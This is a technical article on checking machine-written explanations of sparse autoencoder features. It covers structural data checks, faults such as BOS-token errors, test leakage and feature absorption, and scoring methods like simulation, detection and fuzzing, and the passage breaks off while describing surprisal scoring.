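# Automated validation of sparse autoencoder feature interpretations

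## What a feature, its display and its explanation are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person could name, called features. A large SAE has millions of features, far more than anyone can read through, so another language model writes a short explanation of what each one fires on, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or text in Arabic script. Automated validation means using a program to test those explanations and the stored data behind them.

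The explanations matter because people act on them. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lets visitors search 50 million features and other vectors by the meaning of their explanations. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes steering, in which a user finds a feature by its label and strengthens it to change what the model writes, so a user who trusts a wrong label strengthens the wrong feature.

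### From neurons to features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. The individual numbers, or neurons, are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a unit with a single meaning is called monosemantic.

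The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, but because few concepts are present at any one token, each can have its own direction (a combination of many neurons) without the overlaps doing much harm. Superposition is probably not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues give a toy model with one on/off neuron and four contexts, each followed by a different token. The polysemantic neuron, which fires on two contexts, predicts better than one that fires on a single context, with a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) rather than ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82).

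An SAE looks for the directions. From an activation vector $x$, its encoder computes the feature activations

$$z = f(Wx + b)$$

where $W$ has one row per feature, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and $f$ typically sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $c$ is another offset and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Most of the $z_i$ are zero, so the sum has few nonzero terms. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token.

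Training produces this sparsity by minimising, over a large sample of tokens,

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activation, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. The second term includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise shrink every $z_i$, lengthen every $d_i$ to match, and get the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. Some SAEs drop the activation penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

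Training can favour one concept per feature when the concepts seldom occur together. Suppose Korean text adds a vector $K$ to the activations and HTTP requests add a vector $H$, both of length one and at right angles. An SAE with one direction for each rebuilds $K$ at a penalty of 1 (times $\lambda$). An SAE with the mixed directions $(K+H)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(K-H)/\sqrt{2}$ needs 0.71 of each to rebuild $K$, a penalty of 1.41, and it cannot rebuild $H$ at all, since that would take a negative activation. Because Korean text and HTTP requests seldom occur together, training favours the unmixed pair. If they always occurred together, training would favour the single direction $(K+H)/\sqrt{2}$, which would rebuild both at a penalty of 1.41, against 2 for separate directions. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so expecting one concept per feature assumes that the concepts people recognise also occur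 rarely and independently in the data.

The number of features in an SAE also affects how specific each one is. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on the same model and looked for features that fire on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 512 features, they found one. With 4,096, they found three: one that prefers letters, one that prefers digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384, they found many more. They call this feature splitting. It complicates explanation because "base64 strings" describes the single feature in the smallest SAE well but is too broad for each of the three in the 4,096-feature SAE.

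### What a feature page shows

A feature page collects the information available about one feature. Neuronpedia's site guide, *SAE Features*, lists activation statistics, top activations, the output tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, an explanation (sometimes with a score), and a box where visitors can try the feature on their own text.

Most readers look first at the top examples, the stretches of text on which the feature fired most strongly, with colour marking the activation at each token. Templeton and colleagues draw theirs from the 20 strongest inputs and link to a larger random sample. The stretches can be very short. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines stored data for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in which each activating example is a 17-token window around the strongest activation.

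The histogram shows how often the feature fires at each strength, and it is the main safeguard against reading too much into the top examples. One feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* responds to Arabic script. When its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are in Arabic script; when it is barely active, 25% are. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so even 25% is far above the base rate. The strongest activations of the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet are likewise nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to the feature's name, arguing that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with that bridge. Histograms also differ in what they count. The explorer in *Exploring Text Classification Models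 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts each text once, at its highest activation, so a text with forty weakly active tokens adds one entry to the chart.

The promoted tokens come from the weights alone. For a feature with decoder direction $d$, the calculation in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) is

$$r = d\,W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final internal vector into one raw score (a logit) per vocabulary token. The largest entries of $r$ are the tokens that the feature makes more likely. This is a shortcut, since it skips whatever the later layers do. Bricken and colleagues add that the effect may be too small to matter, or that the feature may fire only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely.

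On one Neuronpedia page, a feature that fires on 0.006% of tokens has the explanation "documentation links and related topics". Its top promoted tokens include "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", and "documentation" itself is among the tokens it suppresses most. The feature plausibly fires just after a mention of documentation and makes the model more likely to predict the section titles that follow. The explanation covers the subject correctly but omits this role.

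For vision models, a grid of images replaces the text. The *Interactive SAE Feature Explorer* displays the images that activate a feature most, with a heatmap over the regions responsible. It also shows images from the 75th percentile of activation, which serve the same purpose as the middle of the histogram. It maps all features as points on a plane using UMAP, an algorithm that flattens high-dimensional data so that close neighbours mostly stay close. Its code offers two such maps, one built from when features fire and one from their directions in the SAE, and features that are neighbours on one may not be neighbours on the other. Hussein and colleagues mapped 16,384 features of Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs from Google DeepMind, and had a language model name the clusters. A map can therefore include machine-written cluster names in addition to the feature explanations, and these names may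 also be wrong.

### How a program writes and tests an explanation

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source pipeline that much later work uses. The paper illustrates the pipeline with a feature that fires on words expressing return or reversal.

The pipeline starts by running the model and its SAE over a large body of text and recording where each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. The record for the return feature includes fragments like "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". Next, the pipeline picks windows of text for the explainer, the language model that writes the explanation. Paulo and colleagues used 40 windows of 32 tokens per feature, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath. Their explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B,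 described the return feature as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", often indicating a return, a reversal or a shift in position, state or context.

A scorer, also a language model, then receives the explanation and a fresh mix of activating and non-activating windows, and has to tell which are which. In the illustration, it answers with three ones and two zeros. The program compares these answers with the recorded activations, and the score is how well they agree. In other scoring tasks, the scorer predicts the activation at each token or judges whether marked tokens fit the explanation. All of these tasks test whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the feature's activations, which is a stricter requirement than sounding right beside the top examples. The return explanation sounds right, but a scorer that reads it literally could also accept "she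 moved to Ohio", which describes directional movement but not a return. This would lower the score only if the test windows include such sentences.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations this way costs $200 per million features. People could not check explanations at anything near that scale. The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has about 34 million features, of which roughly 65% never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million. At one minute per feature and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about a century to check them, and a minute is not long to read 40 windows and decide whether a sentence covers them. The work would also start again with every new SAE, explainer or prompt. Paulo and colleagues collected human ratings for only 81 explanations to compare with their scores.

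### Five kinds of fault

When an explanation does not match its feature, the cause may be at any stage of this process, and a check that catches one cause well may miss the others.

In a *data fault*, the stored activations or examples are wrong, missing or unrepresentative. For example, many models are meant to be run with a special marker at the start of a text, and the vector at the first position is unusually large. If an SAE was trained with the marker but is run without it, the first real word gets that large vector, and features fire on it for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Chen found that activations recomputed for GPT-2 small matched Neuronpedia's public values only when the marker was included.

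In an *explanation fault*, the text is too broad, too narrow or false, or it describes inputs when the feature is about outputs. Paulo and colleagues report an explanation that was too narrow. The explainer saw only the top examples and described the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things, but a wider sample showed that the feature also fires on film buffs and on Buffy, the television character. The same researchers found a feature that is about outputs. It makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but the text that triggers it has no simple description. Sometimes the text is hardly an explanation, as in a Neuronpedia entry that consists of the explainer's working notes, including the line "Let's look for commonalities".

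In a *feature fault*, no single description fits because the feature mixes concepts or covers only part of one. The Arabic feature doesn't fire on some instances of the prefix "al-" (the definite article), and a different Arabic feature fires on exactly those instances. "Arabic script" is therefore too broad for either feature, and an accurate description would need a list of exceptions.

A *dictionary fault* affects the whole SAE: its features look interpretable but do not reflect what the model learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained model, which destroys what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Those are easy to explain, and correct explanations of them would reveal nothing about a trained model. (The remaining features made little sense to the researchers, which they took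 as evidence that their original features did reflect learning.)

Finally, a *scoring fault* means that the score changes, or a high score is possible, for reasons unrelated to the explanation's quality. In the GPT-2 data, Chen tested a rule that ignores the explanation and outputs "yes" whenever the middle token of the window is marked. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating windows) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, but the gap is large.

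### Whether the explanation is right, and whether the feature is worth explaining

People often use one score to judge both an explanation and the feature it describes. Paulo and colleagues propose using scores to judge explanations, but they also expect features with no simple interpretation to score badly, and they suggest that average scores can expose a poor SAE. These uses are reasonable, but they mean that a low score alone could reflect a bad explanation or a feature that is hard to interpret. In another of their examples, the explainer saw a broad sample of one feature's activations and wrote a vague explanation about tokens near prepositions and articles. It scored 0.54 and 0.57 on two tests where guessing gets 0.5. Anyone who saw only those scores would conclude that the feature was hard to interpret. But the explanation was at fault, because when the explainer saw the top examples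 instead, it wrote about food and leftovers, and that explanation scored 0.89 on both tests.

An explanation can score highly even if its feature doesn't matter to the model. An explanation of the "span" feature in the shuffled model, for example, could be perfectly accurate. To be worth explaining, a feature should fire consistently on something and the model should use it. The second condition needs different evidence. Bricken and colleagues remove a feature or force it on and observe how the model's output changes. SAE training never uses these effects, so they independently support the feature if they fit the explanation.

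*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) partly separates the questions. Its prompt tells a language model to rate how consistent a feature's activations are, rate how clear and specific the explanation is, and decide for each example whether the explanation covers it. The separation is incomplete because the second rating is higher for explanations that give a single unified account. If a feature responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, a description of both is correct but will still get a lower rating.

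## Structural checks on stored activations and examples

Every explanation score depends on stored activations, so errors in those activations carry over into the score. Structural checks look for these errors using arithmetic, without a language model, so a pipeline can run them on every feature before it generates any explanations. Most of the checks test only the data, but those for duplicate features and missing coverage also test the SAE.

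### Recomputing the activations

A pipeline can start by rerunning the model and SAE on the stored text and comparing the new activations with the stored ones. The Pearson correlation over all tokens is a simple summary for each feature. It is 1 if the two sets of values rise and fall together exactly and near 0 if they are unrelated. There is no agreed pass mark, but with the same model, SAE and text the correlation should be very close to 1.

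Chen recomputed the GPT-2 small activations without the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token and got a median per-feature correlation of 0.082. With the token at the start of each window, the median was 0.978.

One missing token can do this because the first real word then gets the unusually large vector of the first position. That position is special because attention heads, which move information between tokens, must distribute a fixed amount of attention over the tokens so far. A head with nothing useful to attend to tends to put its attention on the first token. In Chen's data, the vector for the first real word was 29.4 times as long as the median vector, and the word received a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation.

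Suppose a feature's true activation is 10 on the ninth token of a 17-token window and zero elsewhere. If the recomputation gets the ninth token right but adds a false activation of 52.5 on the first token, the first token holds 84% of the total, and the correlation between the recomputed and true activations drops from 1 to about 0.13. A pipeline that made this mistake while collecting data would also fill its top examples with whatever words came first.

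Chen tried two repairs that leave the marker out. Dropping the first position restored the median correlation to 0.985, and centring the vector at each position restored it to 0.994. Centring left the first vector just as long relative to the others, so length alone can't explain the failure. The SAE must be responding to some part of the first vector that centring removes.

Whether to keep the activations on the marker is a separate decision from whether to include it in the input. Paulo and colleagues began every batch of text with the marker but discarded its activations for Google's Gemma models, because they had heard in personal communication that the SAEs for those models were not trained on it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, excludes the start, end and padding markers from every test for the same reason.

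A high correlation still leaves some errors undetected. Correlation ignores scale, so activations that are all double their correct values would pass. A pipeline should therefore compare the maximum values too. If the same faulty code produced both sets of activations, they will agree perfectly. Short windows cause a smaller problem because the recomputation lacks the text that originally came before them. This is probably why Chen's correlation was 0.978 on the stored windows but 0.999 on longer passages, where Neuronpedia had computed activations on exactly the same text.

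### Dead, unsampled and very dense features

The next check counts how often each feature fires in the sample. A feature with too few firings can't fill a feature page or supply separate examples for testing. If the count is zero, the feature may be dead, meaning that no input makes it fire, or the sample may not contain the kind of text that makes it fire.

Paulo and colleagues show how much the sample matters by counting firings over 10 million tokens for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9b. They used two text collections, RedPajama-v2 and the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data.

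| Features in SAE | Text | Context length | Fired fewer than 200 times | Never fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | not reported | 5% |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | about 10% | not reported |

The first three rows describe the same SAE. Only 1% of its features stayed silent on the Pile, so at least 14 of the 15 percentage points in the first row were features that could fire but didn't in that sample, or roughly 18,000 features per layer. A program that deleted every silent feature after the first run would have deleted these working features. The smaller SAE had fewer rarely firing features on the same text, which Paulo and colleagues take as a sign that the larger one learned more features specific to its training data. The count of silent features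 in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet also used only 10 million tokens, so it may include working features too.

A zero count is stronger evidence that a feature rarely or never fires when the sample is larger. If a feature fires independently at a rate $p$ per token, the probability of missing it in $N$ tokens is about $e^{-pN}$. A feature that fires on average once per 10 million tokens will be absent from about 37% of 10-million-token samples. A zero count in a sample of that size rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 per 10 million. The real uncertainty is larger because features often fire many times in one document and not at all in thousands of others.

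*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same SAE design left almost no dead features on GPT-2, but 72% of its features were dead on AlphaFold3, a protein structure prediction model. The paper traces this to activations that are far from zero on average. A feature whose encoder direction points away from that average has a negative value before the SAE's cutoff on every input, so it never fires and gets no training signal. A more direct test than counting would be to record the highest value each silent feature reaches before the cutoff. A feature that comes close to firing is probably rare, while one that stays far below the cutoff on varied text is more likely dead.

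Papers also define "dead" differently. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts features that never fire on its evaluation set. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses the word during training for a feature that has not been among the most active for the past 5 million inputs. A percentage of dead features therefore means little without the text, context length and number of tokens used to measure it. Papers should also report this percentage next to any average explanation score. Karvonen and colleagues compute their average on 1,000 features that are not dead, so an SAE could score well even if most of its features were dead.

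At the other extreme, some features fire on almost every token. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) measured density, the share of tokens on which a feature fires, over 500,000 tokens and found a few such features. Neither high nor low density proves that a feature is faulty. The paper found no correlation between density and how well explanations predicted firing, and one of its best-explained features, about an elevated hemidiaphragm, fired on 159 tokens (0.03%).

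A feature that fires very rarely or almost always is hard to test. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens in total. A random test set will probably contain neither. An explanation that mentions only Socrates would then get perfect accuracy, because it would correctly predict that the feature never fires on that set. For a feature that is nearly always on, the test set would instead lack negative examples, so it couldn't show that an explanation is too broad. A pipeline should flag both kinds of feature and choose their test examples deliberately. Firing counts also don't measure variety, since a feature with 10,000 firings may have fired on the same word every time.

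### Keeping test examples separate

The examples used to test an explanation should not include any that the explainer read. Otherwise, an explanation that only lists those examples gets credit for predicting them. To check this, the program identifies each window by its document and position and reports a failure for any window that appears in both the explainer's examples and the test examples.

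Chen found such a failure in delphi, the open-source code that implements the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. The code resets its random number generator to the same seed before drawing the explainer's examples and again before drawing the test examples, so 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature were also given to the explainer. Chen noticed this while reproducing the sampler and reports no estimate of its effect on scores. As a rough illustration, if a scorer recognised 70% of new activating examples and all of the reused ones, it would get 38 of 50 right, or 76%. An increase of six points matters when two explainers differ by only a few points, and the reuse favours the explainer that copies phrases from its examples.

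Comparing positions misses sentences duplicated across documents, which are common in web text, so removing these duplicates requires comparing the text itself. Even two sets of examples with no overlap can be unrepresentative if both come from the strongest activations.

### Duplicate features

Two features are near-duplicates if they add almost the same vector to the reconstruction. The standard measure is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions:

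$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. *Tree SAE* (2026) finds each feature's highest similarity to any other feature and averages these values over the SAE. The average is easy to compare between SAEs, but it can hide a small group of duplicates among thousands of distinct features.

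Zhang and Wang instead count pairs of features whose decoder similarity is above 0.7, and they repeat the analysis at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. They argue that a good SAE should have one feature per concept and one concept per feature, which they call an atomic interpretable unit basis. They compare decoders because the decoder direction determines what a feature contributes, while the encoder determines when it fires. They found that features with more similar decoder directions also tend to have more similar explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.42, which partly supports this choice.

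They also ask which features are redundant. A feature's dominance on an input $x$ is its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{z_i(x)}{\sum_j z_j(x)}$$

A few features account for a large share of the activation on an input. The ten that fire most often supply 7.8% of it in the median SAE and over 30% in some SAEs. Zhang and Wang ranked features by average dominance and found that, in the median SAE, those in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. So the features a user is most likely to encounter when tracing a model's behaviour are also the most likely to have near-duplicates.

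Two features with a high cosine similarity can fire on different tokens, so one is not necessarily redundant. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. The features fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times on the same token. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations at positions where neither feature was active. Each addition raised the score of the output token "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61). They use the term feature sharding for this pattern, in which two features have nearly the same effect on the output but fire in different contexts. Of the similar pairs they examined, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. A pipeline should therefore compare firing positions as well as directions before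 it merges two features or gives them the same explanation.

### Polysemantic features behind a good average

Dominance also affects how to read an SAE's average explanation score. A plain average gives a feature that supplies a tenth of the activation the same weight as one that hardly fires, so a few dominant polysemantic features would barely lower it. Zhang and Wang's alternative, DAME, samples features from every level of dominance and reports each level separately. Grouping the features requires only stored activations, but scoring them requires a language model. The model receives an explanation and three examples with low, medium and high activation, and ranks the examples by activation. A feature's score is the share of questions in which the model gets the exact order right. Random guessing would get one in six.

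Across the SAEs tested, the most dominant quarter averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The difference is small, but it holds in 65% of the SAEs and is larger in some designs. In BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active features per token, the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant 69.9%. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant difference, possibly because their training settings left more features active at once.

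A low ranking score could also mean that the explanation is poor. Zhang and Wang address this with 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data, where they know the true concepts and don't need a language model as a judge. There too, dominant features were less likely to fire on only one concept. The evidence supports reporting scores by dominance, but a gap of about two points doesn't justify assuming that any particular dominant feature is polysemantic.

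### Features that fail to fire where they should

A feature can match its explanation every time it fires and still fail to fire in many cases that the explanation covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a Gemma Scope SAE that seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such words but not on "short". Another feature, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, also carries the information that the word begins with S. They call this effect "feature absorption" because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

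Absorption follows from the training penalty. Suppose that "starts with S" adds a vector $S$ to the activations and "short" adds a vector $T$, both of length one and at right angles. If the SAE has a feature for each vector, both features must be active to rebuild the activations on "short", giving a penalty of 2. If it instead has features for $S$ and $(S+T)/\sqrt{2}$, the combined feature can rebuild them alone, giving a penalty of 1.41. The penalty on other words beginning with S is 1 either way, so the total penalty is lower when the general feature is inactive on "short". This can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". More training would not correct absorption, because absorption lowers the loss.

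Detecting absorption requires knowing where the general feature should have fired. Chanin and colleagues use first letters because they are known for every word. For each letter, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. They then find the SAE feature that best detects the letter and keep adding features as long as each one raises F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This step keeps ordinary feature splitting from counting as absorption. If the SAE has separate features for "l" and "L", for example, both count as main features for that letter.

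Next, they collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main feature is silent. For each word, they estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's ability to name the letter, measured as the score of the right letter minus the average score of the others. Absorption has occurred if one feature has a much larger effect than any other and its decoder direction is at least slightly aligned with the probe (a cosine similarity above 0.025). The absorption rate is

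$$\frac{\text{words with absorption}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The "short" feature meets both conditions. Its similarity to the "starts with S" probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component from the feature, the feature no longer affected spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones.

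This rate is probably too low, as they acknowledge, because it ignores cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorption. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another token. Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure to cover these cases. They drop the estimate of each feature's effect on the output and instead measure how much each feature adds along the probe direction $p$. If $M$ is the sum of $z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$ over the main features and $A$ is the same sum over other features that point the same way, the score for a word is

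$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

provided that the probe is right and the main features account for less of the probe direction than the model's own activation does. (Decoder directions and $p$ have length one here.) If the main feature contributes 6 and others contribute 4, the score is 0.4, while the original measure would record no absorption because the main feature fired.

The revised measure may count too much, because its published settings let any feature with a positive contribution qualify, however slight its alignment with the probe. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a self-published test by kubadvorak on Gemma 2 models, applied both measures to whether a word is capitalised. The revised measure gave 0.12, compared with 0.03 for a random direction, and the measure based on effects gave zero. This is one unreviewed result on one property, but it is a reason not to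 treat the revised score as proof of absorption. Absorption figures from different papers are also hard to compare because the settings vary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which extends the test from letters to families of concepts, allows at most three absorbing features and requires a similarity of 0.1.

In *SAEBench*, which keeps settings constant, absorption got worse in every SAE design as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features together. Explanation scores generally improved over the same range. Both trends are plausible together because a narrower feature is easier to describe, and a test with ten random windows will seldom include the word "short", so it usually won't expose the gap in "starts with S". The absorption test exposes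 such gaps, but only for concepts with labels for every word, which cover a tiny part of any SAE.

### Checks on the record itself

The remaining checks look for mistakes in storing and labelling the results. Many are engineering practice, and no study has measured how often they find mistakes. A program can reject explanations that are empty, identical across many features or full of the explainer's working notes. It can also confirm that the layer, SAE version and feature number in the record match those in the pipeline. A feature number that is off by one is hard to spot because the neighbouring feature's page looks normal. The program can find this error by recomputing the activations for the feature and its neighbours. If the activations stored under feature 500 match those recomputed for feature 501, the numbering is wrong. This test would miss an explanation attached to the wrong feature,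 so the record should also identify the examples the explainer used.

The program can check that each window has the expected length, contains the recorded peak and decodes to readable text. Among the 1,250 stored windows for Chen's first 50 features, only 6 were not 17 tokens long. Text encoding was a much bigger problem. To build longer passages from stored windows, Chen's program joined the tokens as text and then split the result into tokens again, and 359 of the 392 passages came out with garbled characters.

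Chen found that delphi's option for centring windows on the peak is reversed, so turning it on produces uncentred windows. A pipeline should measure where the peaks are instead of trusting the option, especially since a peak in a fixed position can reveal the answer to a scoring question.

Finally, a program can recompute each score from the scorer's individual answers. Neuronpedia's displayed score differed from Chen's recalculation in 112 of 1,001 runs, although the averages were close (0.845 and 0.838). Recomputing checks only the arithmetic. The stored runs omit which tokens were marked for the scorer, so a reader can't tell from them alone whether it was asked about the right ones.

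## Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Once the stored activations pass these checks, a pipeline can test the explanation by asking a scorer to predict them. In the four common versions of this task, the scorer predicts a number for every token, a yes or no for a whole window, a yes or no for some marked tokens, or the text itself. The same explanation can do well on one version and badly on another.

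### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation to test explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The scorer reads an explanation and a passage, then predicts how active the neuron is at each token. If $a_t$ is the true activation at token $t$ and $s_t$ is the prediction, the score is the Pearson correlation

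$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are averages over the test tokens.

The scorer can write the number for each token one at a time or predict all the numbers at once. To predict them all at once, the prompt includes a placeholder for each number, and the program computes each expected value from the probabilities the scorer assigns to the possible numbers. This is several times cheaper, but Paulo and colleagues point out that providers of the leading closed models don't let users see those probabilities.

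Simulation detects explanations that point to the right text but the wrong tokens. For one feature in Gemma 2 9b, the explanation is about URLs that contain query parameters, and it gets a simulation score of only 0.19. The explanation is roughly right, but the feature fires on certain parts of a URL and the scorer had to guess which.

Simulation is worse at catching explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind the delphi pipeline, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer given only the explanation "the word 'stop'" will predict activation on every "stop", but its predictions can still correlate highly with the real activations if the test text contains few other uses of the word. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked OpenAI's GPT-4 explanations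 against the strings that actually activate each neuron and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. OpenAI had noted a related limit in its summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where it said that a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on text unlike the test text.

Typical simulation scores are low. In a test on 100 features, Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.29 for explanations by Llama 3.1 70B and 0.36 for explanations by a person. The unit being explained affects the score as much as the wording does. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Bills and colleagues alternated between explaining a direction in the model's activations and adjusting the direction to fit the explanation. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons in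 the same layer.

### Detection

Detection is a simpler task in which the scorer judges only whether a window of text activates the feature. The scorer receives the explanation and five unmarked windows in shuffled order, and returns a 1 or a 0 for each. Paulo and colleagues argue that ignoring activation strength loses little information, because a sparse feature is inactive almost everywhere and most of the variation in its activation is between off and on. In their main comparisons, they test each explanation on 100 activating and 100 non-activating windows and score it by the share of correct answers.

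A scorer can do well on detection without identifying which token the feature fires on, so detection would penalize the URL explanation less. It does catch explanations that describe the wrong kind of text, or something so common that it fits most windows.

The score also depends on the scorer. With the same explanations, the median detection score was 0.74 when Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer and 0.70 when the much smaller 8B version was. The prompt may matter too. Paulo and colleagues' published detection prompt has the scorer return 1 if "the sentence is correctly labeled", but detection windows have no labels. The wording fits fuzzing, the next task. In the prompt's worked example, the explanation is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. The sample answer marks a window about a defensive end as not matching, but marks one about tackles and guards as matching. Nobody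 seems to have measured whether the wording or the example affects the scores.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues use a form of detection. GPT-4o mini receives an explanation and 14 unmarked windows, and lists the ones it predicts will activate the feature. Two of the windows have the strongest activations, two are sampled in proportion to activation, and ten are random. The score is plain accuracy. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the threshold for firing is 1% of the highest activation in the feature's top windows.

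### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, the scorer receives the explanation and five windows of text in which some tokens are marked. The marked tokens are ones where the feature fired in some windows and ones where it didn't in others. For each window, the scorer returns 1 only if it judges that every marked token fits the explanation. The score is again the share of correct answers.

Fuzzing directs the scorer to particular tokens, so it tests whether the explanation identifies the right ones. It is less demanding than simulation because the scorer judges existing marks. The URL explanation that scored 0.19 on simulation scored 0.97 on fuzzing. The scorer accepted marks on part of a link and rejected marks on ordinary words, but it never had to choose between the parts of a link.

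An explanation that describes only the tokens, and not the context they appear in, can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature explained as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal or descriptive tone. The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The feature fires on verbs in sentences like "This is needed because Magento...". When "is needed" was marked, the scorer recognised a linking verb and accepted the sentence. Without the marks, it rejected the same sentences and accepted others in which the feature did not fire, such as one that says a neuroscientist "calls the research a technologic tour de force". Most English sentences contain a verb of this kind, so the explanation gives a scorer almost no way to tell which passages activate the feature.

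The size of the gap depends on how common the token is. Suppose a feature fires on "the" in legal documents, and its explanation is just "the word 'the'". If "the" makes up 5% of tokens, a single wrongly placed mark falls on a "the" about 5% of the time. A perfect reader would accept every correct mark and 5% of the wrong ones, scoring about 0.975 on fuzzing. But about 81% of random 32-token windows contain at least one "the" (one minus $0.95^{32}$). The same reader would accept all of the activating windows and 81% of the others, for a detection score of about 0.60. If the token were a rare word that appears once in 10,000 tokens, both scores would be close to 1 even though the explanation leaves out the context.

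### Surprisal

In surprisal scoring, the scorer doesn't answer questions. It is a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, and the program measures how much the explanation helps it to predict each window. For a window $x$ and an explanation $z$, Paulo and colleagues compute

$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

where $\tilde z$ is a fixed filler description, "Various unrelated sentences." Subtracting the second term is necessary because some windows are easy to predict whatever the description.

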